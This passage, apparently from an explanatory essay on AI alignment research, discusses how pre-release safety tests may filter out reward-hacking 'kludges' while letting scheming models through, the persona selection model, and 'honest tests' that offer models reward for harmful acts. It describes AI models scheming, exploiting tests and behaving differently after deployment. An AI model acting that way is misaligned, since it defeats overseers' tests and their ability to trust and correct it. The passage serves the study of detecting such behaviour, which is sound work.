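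Testing before release adds another filter. Suppose training produces 1,000 cheating kludges for every schemer. If safety tests reject 99% of the kludges but only half of the schemers, kludges outnumber schemers by only 20 to 1 among the models that pass. The tests remove nearly all of the cheating kludges, but schemers make up a larger share of the bad models that remain. Mallen and Shlegeris warn of this effect, though they add that schemers may make mistakes and get caught, particularly if they can't tell a test from a real opportunity.

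Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the model may already have learned a deceptive character, and a filter would need far fewer steps to find it than to build deception from small changes. The filter could equally well favor an honest character if honesty scored well.

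It is also hard to tell whether an agent is planning. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that today's incidents come from models with coherent long-term schemes, but says that such a model could look identical to one that was only exploiting a test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the difference still matters because the same behavior in training can lead to very different behavior after release. It also concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them.

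One way to get evidence is to change what an action leads to, as with the simpler programs. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the habit away. An honest agent and a schemer that wants to be deployed should both refuse, so a refusal doesn't distinguish between them. To tell them apart, researchers would probably have to examine the computations inside the model, which the model is less able to fake than its behavior, although those readings can be wrong too.
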